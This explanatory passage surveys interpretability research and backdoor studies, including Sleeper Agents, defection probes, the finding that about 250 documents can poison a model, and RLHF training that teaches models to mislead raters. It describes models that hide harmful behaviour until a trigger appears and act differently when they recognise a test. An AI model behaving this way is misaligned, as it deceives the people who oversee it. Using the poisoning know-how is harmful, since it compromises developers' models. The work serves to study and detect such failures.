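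Elhage and colleagues found that training produces such arrangements. When features were common, their networks stored the most important ones and ignored the rest. When each of five features was absent 90% of the time, a network with two dimensions stored all five as a pentagon. Larger networks have room for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The researchers warned that it was very unclear how much of this applies to real networks.

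### Dictionaries for language models

If features share neurons, researchers have to find the directions some other way. The most popular tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on a language model's activations. It takes in the list of activations h at one point in the model, converts it into a much longer list z that is mostly zeros, and uses z to rebuild the original:

ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ.

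Here b is a fixed starting point, and d₁ to dₘ are directions that training also adjusts. Together these directions form a "dictionary" of candidate features. A typical loss is

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|),

where the first part penalises errors in the rebuilt activations and the second penalises using many entries at once. In the triangle example, a successful dictionary would have the three entries w₁, w₂ and w₃, even though the network stores only two numbers. Early dictionaries for small language models contained entries for DNA sequences and legal terms, and researchers later built them for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

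The ideas that features are directions and that circuits connect them therefore carried over from the image work, but the hope that each neuron would represent one concept did not. The pictures did not carry over either. Anyone can see a curve in a feature visualisation, whereas a dictionary feature comes with a list of passages that activate it and, often, a description generated by another language model of what they may have in common. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats such a description as a hypothesis that researchers should test on new passages, including some that resemble the originals but should not activate the feature.

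Tests by intervention also carried over. A researcher strengthens or removes a feature and checks whether the model's output changes as predicted. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe one way this test can mislead, which Makelov and colleagues had identified. Suppose that one internal number is 1 for sentences about Paris and −1 for sentences about Rome, but nothing later in the model uses it. A second number could change the answer but is always 0 in ordinary use. A researcher takes the direction that mixes the two numbers equally and copies the Paris sentence's value along it into the Rome sentence. The pair changes from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), which changes the answer, but through a route the model never normally uses. The test can also miss a feature that the model does use, because removing it may have no effect if the same information reaches the output another way.

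### Sanity checks for dictionaries

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, borrowed the idea of a sanity check as well as the title from the heatmap study. They first built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time and some much more common than others. Four leading kinds of sparse autoencoder accounted for about 71% of the variation in these activations, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all among the most common. The fourth recovered 43%.

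Nobody knows the true features of real language models, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary dictionaries with versions in which they had fixed part of the autoencoder at random values or kept it close to those values.

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of rebuilt activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well descriptions fit the entries | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few entries | 0.72 | 0.69 |
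| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The trained dictionaries may still have learned something despite these results. The rest of each partly random autoencoder was trained as usual, and one version had considerable room to learn because it could turn its directions by up to 37 degrees from their random starting points. The problem is that the measures barely distinguish a dictionary that was free to find the model's features from one that was not. Lamsiyah and colleagues also report that other researchers ran a test closer to the 2018 original by randomising the language model itself. In several settings, the resulting dictionaries had summary scores similar to those of dictionaries from a trained model.

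### Do dictionaries beat simpler methods?

A dictionary could be imperfect and still useful. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 classification tasks, such as recognising whether a headline had appeared on a front page. The usual tool for such tasks is a linear probe trained directly on a model's activations. The researchers took a set of standard methods, picked whichever did best on validation data, and measured its score on separate test data. They then repeated this with dictionary-based probes added to the set.

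With plentiful data, the user picked a dictionary probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. Dictionary probes also had no advantage when data was scarce or classes were unbalanced. In direct comparisons, they did no better than a standard probe when some labels were wrong or the test data differed from the training data. The researchers had wanted the method to succeed, and in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* they describe being "initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared once they built a strong baseline.

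Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind got a similar result on a safety problem, detecting harmful requests disguised by jailbreaks. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on jailbreaks they hadn't trained on. Probes that used about 20 dictionary entries did well on material like their training data but distinctly worse on new jailbreaks. The researchers had expected these probes to handle new jailbreaks better, because they thought a probe that used a few meaningful features would rely less on spurious correlations. The two studies share two researchers, so they are not fully independent.

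Dictionaries also did poorly at steering, in which researchers change a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations. One benchmark that Lamsiyah and colleagues review tested whether steering could make a model answer in a chosen language. A direction calculated from the difference between average activations scored 84.5, and the same method applied to dictionary entries scored 42.3. The two scores came from different layers, so the dictionary may not explain the whole gap.

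A simple direction was also useful in Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness. Claude Sonnet 4.5's misbehaviour rate on existing alignment tests was 0%, but it rose to about 8% when researchers subtracted a direction associated with recognising tests, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and dictionary features did not work better.

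Google DeepMind's team gave dictionaries lower priority after its own probing results and similar findings by other researchers. It has also moved away from reverse-engineering whole networks, but it still considers dictionaries useful for finding things nobody thought to look for, such as a hidden goal. Smith and colleagues, for instance, had taken their harmful and harmless requests from different datasets, much as Covid researchers had taken X-rays from different hospitals. Dictionary entries revealed that the two sets also differed in formatting, such as whether a request ended in a bracket, and the team removed these shortcuts. But Kantamneni and colleagues could find similar faults in datasets with simpler methods. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) tested dictionaries on small models deliberately trained to have quirks, but left dictionaries out of its main results because noise hid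 most of the signal on unrelated prompts.

### Does superposition cause adversarial examples?

Superposition also suggests an explanation for the image attacks. In the triangle example, each feature slightly disturbs the readings of the other two. Suppose that a network stores 1,000 other features whose directions each overlap with a target feature by 0.02. An attacker who changes every one of them by 0.05, always in the direction that raises the target, adds

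1,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 1

to its reading, as much as if the feature were really there. This is the same adding up of small effects that Goodfellow and colleagues described for pixels. In Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, vulnerability to attack more than tripled as superposition formed.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They point out that this would explain why adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, since a network with less superposition can store fewer features. In toy networks, they found that more superposition made attacks more damaging and that adversarial training reduced superposition.

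Gorton and Lewis's evidence from ResNet18, a real image classifier, is less direct. Nobody can measure superposition in such a network, so they used the errors of sparse autoencoders as a stand-in, reasoning that more crowded features are harder to reconstruct. The errors were smaller for networks trained to resist attacks. A multi-step attack on an ordinary network also raised the average number of active dictionary entries in the last stage from 126 to 351, as expected if attacks work by disturbing many features at once.

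Korznikov and colleagues' results weaken the first of these findings, because a dictionary can rebuild activations well without recovering the true features. Reduced superposition could also be a by-product of robustness rather than its cause. If Ilyas and colleagues are right that robust networks stop using fragile patterns in the data, those networks would have fewer features to store. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to reduce superposition in a real network without adversarial training and then attack it, which they do not yet know how to do.

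## How did planted triggers become a test case for deceptive language models?

Someone who controls part of a network's training can plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Adversarial examples, by contrast, exploit weaknesses that training left by accident. Computer vision researchers studied backdoors as sabotage by an outsider. Alignment researchers later planted them in their own models to imitate an AI system that behaves well in training and badly afterwards.

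### A mark on a stop sign

Training a network is expensive, so many people pay someone else to do it or download a finished one. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg showed what a dishonest supplier could do in *BadNets* (2017). They first trained a network on unaltered photographs to find American road signs and sort them into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. They then trained three more on data that also included altered photographs, in which a stop sign had a small mark on it and was labelled as a speed-limit sign in the training data. Each of these three networks had a different mark, about the size of a sticky note.

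| Network | Ordinary signs classified correctly | Marked stop signs classified as speed-limit signs |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | – |
| First mark | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Second mark | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Third mark | 90.2% | 93.7% |

The researchers also stuck a paper note on a real stop sign near their office, and a backdoored network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Stickers can fool a classifier without a backdoor too, but then the attacker has to search for a pattern that works. Here the attacker chose the mark first and trained the network to respond to it.

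A held-out test set doesn't reveal the backdoor, because none of its pictures carries the mark. Guessing the mark is impractical, because even a customer who knew that it was four bright pixels in a 28-by-28-pixel picture would have nearly 16 billion arrangements to try. Closer attention to the ordinary test results might have helped expose one of the three backdoored networks, which recognised 76.3% of unmarked speed-limit signs, compared with 88.3% for the network without a backdoor.

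The backdoor also survived some retraining. The researchers took a backdoored network and retrained its final layers on unaltered Swedish signs, as a customer might. It then classified 74.9% of ordinary Swedish signs correctly but 61.6% of marked ones. A network without the backdoor, retrained the same way, scored 72.7% and 70.2%. Some neurons in the layers they did not retrain responded only when the mark was present.

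### What the image defences looked for

Neural Cleanse, an early and much-studied defence, tries to reconstruct the trigger. As *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) explains, a backdoor gives every picture a short route to the attacker's label. For each label k, the software therefore looks for the smallest change v that sends pictures of all other kinds there:

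minimise |v| subject to f(x + v) = k for nearly every picture x,

where f is the classifier and |v| is the total size of the change. This resembles the search in the first adversarial attacks, except that one change has to work on all the pictures. If nine of ten labels need a change of size 100 and the tenth needs only 20, the tenth is suspicious. The defender can then retrain the network to ignore the reconstructed trigger.

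*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out that the method assumes the trigger covers a small area of the picture. According to *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), most defences of the time became less effective as the trigger grew. The method can also raise false alarms, because networks without backdoors still have adversarial examples. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that Neural Cleanse found a nearly perfect "trigger" for a label that nobody had attacked. On CIFAR-10, one reconstructed trigger looked like an aeroplane, and the network labelled it as one.

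This search is hard to apply to language models because it runs once for each label, and a language model has no short list of outputs that an attacker might want. Rando and colleagues add that an attacker could interfere with any stage of a language model's training, and that a later stage may overwrite a backdoor planted in an earlier one. TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoors, shifted its emphasis over time from detecting to removing them. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) calls for defences at every stage of a model's production.

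### From sabotage to deception

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic used backdoors to study a different danger. A model might have an aim its developers would reject, understand that revealing it in tests would get the model shut down, and so behave well until it was in use. *AI Sleeper Agents*, a commentary on the paper, points out that such a model could come from deliberate sabotage or arise by accident.

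The researchers had no natural example to study, so they built an imitation. A simple cue in the prompt indicated whether the model was still in training or already in use. According to Anthropic, some of the models were helpful and harmless when the cue indicated training but wrote code with hidden security flaws when it indicated use. Others answered normally until the cue changed, then replied to everything with an insult. The trigger, which had previously represented an attacker's secret mark, now represented the model's belief that training was over, much as a real model might recognise that it is being tested.

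Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the behaviour with safety training. The behaviour could survive supervised training on good answers, reinforcement learning from human ratings and adversarial training, according to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025). Sometimes adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour better. Larger models were more likely to keep the backdoor.

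The loss helps to explain these failures. Developers who don't know the trigger can only lower

E[ L(θ, x, y) ] over prompts x that lack the trigger,

where y is the answer they want. A model that has become harmless and a model that misbehaves only when it sees the exact trigger can have the same loss. Safety training may still change the hidden behaviour as a side effect, but nothing in the formula requires it to.

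Whether that side effect occurs seems to depend on details. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication with two Llama models, one with 8 billion weights and one with 70 billion. Whether further training removed the backdoor depended partly on the optimization algorithm the researchers had used to plant it. They also trained models to talk like pirates, and predict that this would have removed the backdoor from Anthropic's models. They dispute the impression that no available training would have worked, but not the original results. Pirate training may suppress a backdoor without erasing it, so the behaviour could return when the model goes back to speaking normally.

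Further training can also strengthen a backdoor. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary reinforcement learning on clean data could make an almost dormant planted behaviour common.

### A detector made from two sentences

In April 2024 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a very simple probe could tell when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. They gave the model a short question about whether it was a helpful AI, once followed by "no" and once by "yes", and recorded its activations at the last token each time. Subtracting one list from the other gave a direction d:

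d = h("no") − h("yes"), score of a prompt = d · h(prompt).

Here h is the list of activations, and the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. A high score predicts misbehaviour. The probe used only the prompt, before the model had written anything. Its AUC was 0.993, although the two sentences contained neither the trigger nor any flawed code. Similar probes worked on every sleeper agent the researchers tested. On an ordinary Claude 2 model, the same method found no difference between prompts with and without the trigger, as it should.

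The probe worked so well partly because the signal was unusually strong. Directions derived from questions about plain facts reached AUCs of up to 0.987. Random directions did poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953. In the middle layers, whether the model would misbehave was the largest source of variation in its activations on programming questions. MacDiarmid and colleagues suspected that their method of planting the backdoor might have made this signal so prominent.

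If a trigger is rare, even an excellent probe would raise mostly false alarms. Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, and that a probe catches 99% of those prompts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million prompts, the probe would catch 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

A developer checking a model before release has a harder task, because the test prompts probably won't contain the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes some progress. On an open copy of a sleeper agent, its method ranked a group of prompts related in meaning to the trigger above all others. None of these prompts set off the behaviour, but an investigator would know from them where to look.

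### How many documents does an attacker need?

Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors themselves, but an outsider would have to get altered text into a developer's training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how much text this would take. The study was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

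Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 altered documents into the training text. The planted behaviour was harmless. The model produced gibberish after a trigger phrase and wrote normally otherwise. One hundred documents were too few to plant the behaviour, but 250 were enough at every model size.

Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. The altered documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the two assumptions compare as follows:

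| Model size (weights) | Training text (tokens) | Altered documents at a 0.1% share | Share taken up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | about 7,000 | 0.0035% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | about 155,000 | 0.00016% |

If attackers had to supply a fixed share of the training text, larger models would be safer, because they are trained on more text and an attacker would need to produce more of it. Because a fixed number of documents is enough, larger models lack that protection, and their larger collections also offer more places to insert the documents. One likely reason the number stays fixed is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to weaken what the model learns from the altered documents. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn more from each example.

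The same pattern appeared when, during later training, they planted a different backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the number of altered examples needed.

The study did not show that 250 documents would compromise a finished chatbot. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive realistic safety training, and in one experiment further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Their largest model was also small by current standards, and Anthropic acknowledges that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviour. It also argues that an attacker's main difficulty has always been getting documents into the data a developer uses, rather than writing enough of them.

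### Is planted deception a fair test?

Researchers call models with deliberately planted flaws "model organisms", after the animals that biologists study in laboratories. *Scheming AIs* (2023), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, describes the idea as studying parts of a threat in artificial conditions, then moving step by step towards realism. The main objection is that planted deception may be easier or harder to find than deception that arises in training, so a detector's score on one may be a poor guide to its score on the other.

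There is good evidence that planted behavior can be too easy to detect. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 model organisms and found that how their activations differed from the original models' often revealed what the extra training was about. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, researchers planted three harmless habits in small models by seven methods, and adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. How easily they could detect a habit still varied greatly with the method. Habits were often harder to find when the researchers mixed them into the model's original training, as might happen naturally, and much harder when a model learned them by imitating another that already had them.

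Planting a habit crudely can also make it harder to detect. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that models in one public collection had lost some of their general conversational ability, and that their written reasoning was easy to tell apart from the original model's. In another collection of 19 models, a tool that translates activations into words revealed the planted habit more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). A poor result on a damaged model may therefore understate what the tool can do.

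Planted triggers may also involve little deception. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), fine-tuning shapes what a model does more than what it believes, so a backdoored model may be responding to its trigger by reflex. A probe that detects this reflex would not necessarily detect a plan to mislead someone.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested a probe on misleading behaviour that nobody had planted. They used ordinary reinforcement learning to train models to answer questions about long passages and write programs. Afterwards the models were hardly more accurate, but people approved their work more often. The share of wrong programs that people accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. An improved version of Anthropic's probe still worked well on a sleeper agent but did little better than guessing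 on these models.

This result is a serious warning about relying on sleeper agents as a benchmark, but the two tasks differ in more than their origin. A probe can succeed on a sleeper agent by detecting the cue that triggers its misbehavior, whereas Wen and colleagues' models had no such cue. Those models may also have believed some of their wrong answers, in which case a probe had no concealed knowledge to find.

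MacDiarmid and colleagues had themselves raised the main objection, that their work provides little information about what naturally deceptive models would look like inside. They still hoped that a model that reaches an answer deceptively would have different activations from one that reaches it honestly, and they made it a priority to create conditions in which deception might emerge without anyone planting it.

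They also maintained that *Sleeper Agents* shows developers cannot count on existing safety training to correct deception if it arises. This claim is more modest than saying deception is likely, but it too assumes that natural deception would be about as hard to remove as the planted kind. The Llama replication weakens that assumption, because the backdoor's persistence in that study depended on how the researchers had planted it.
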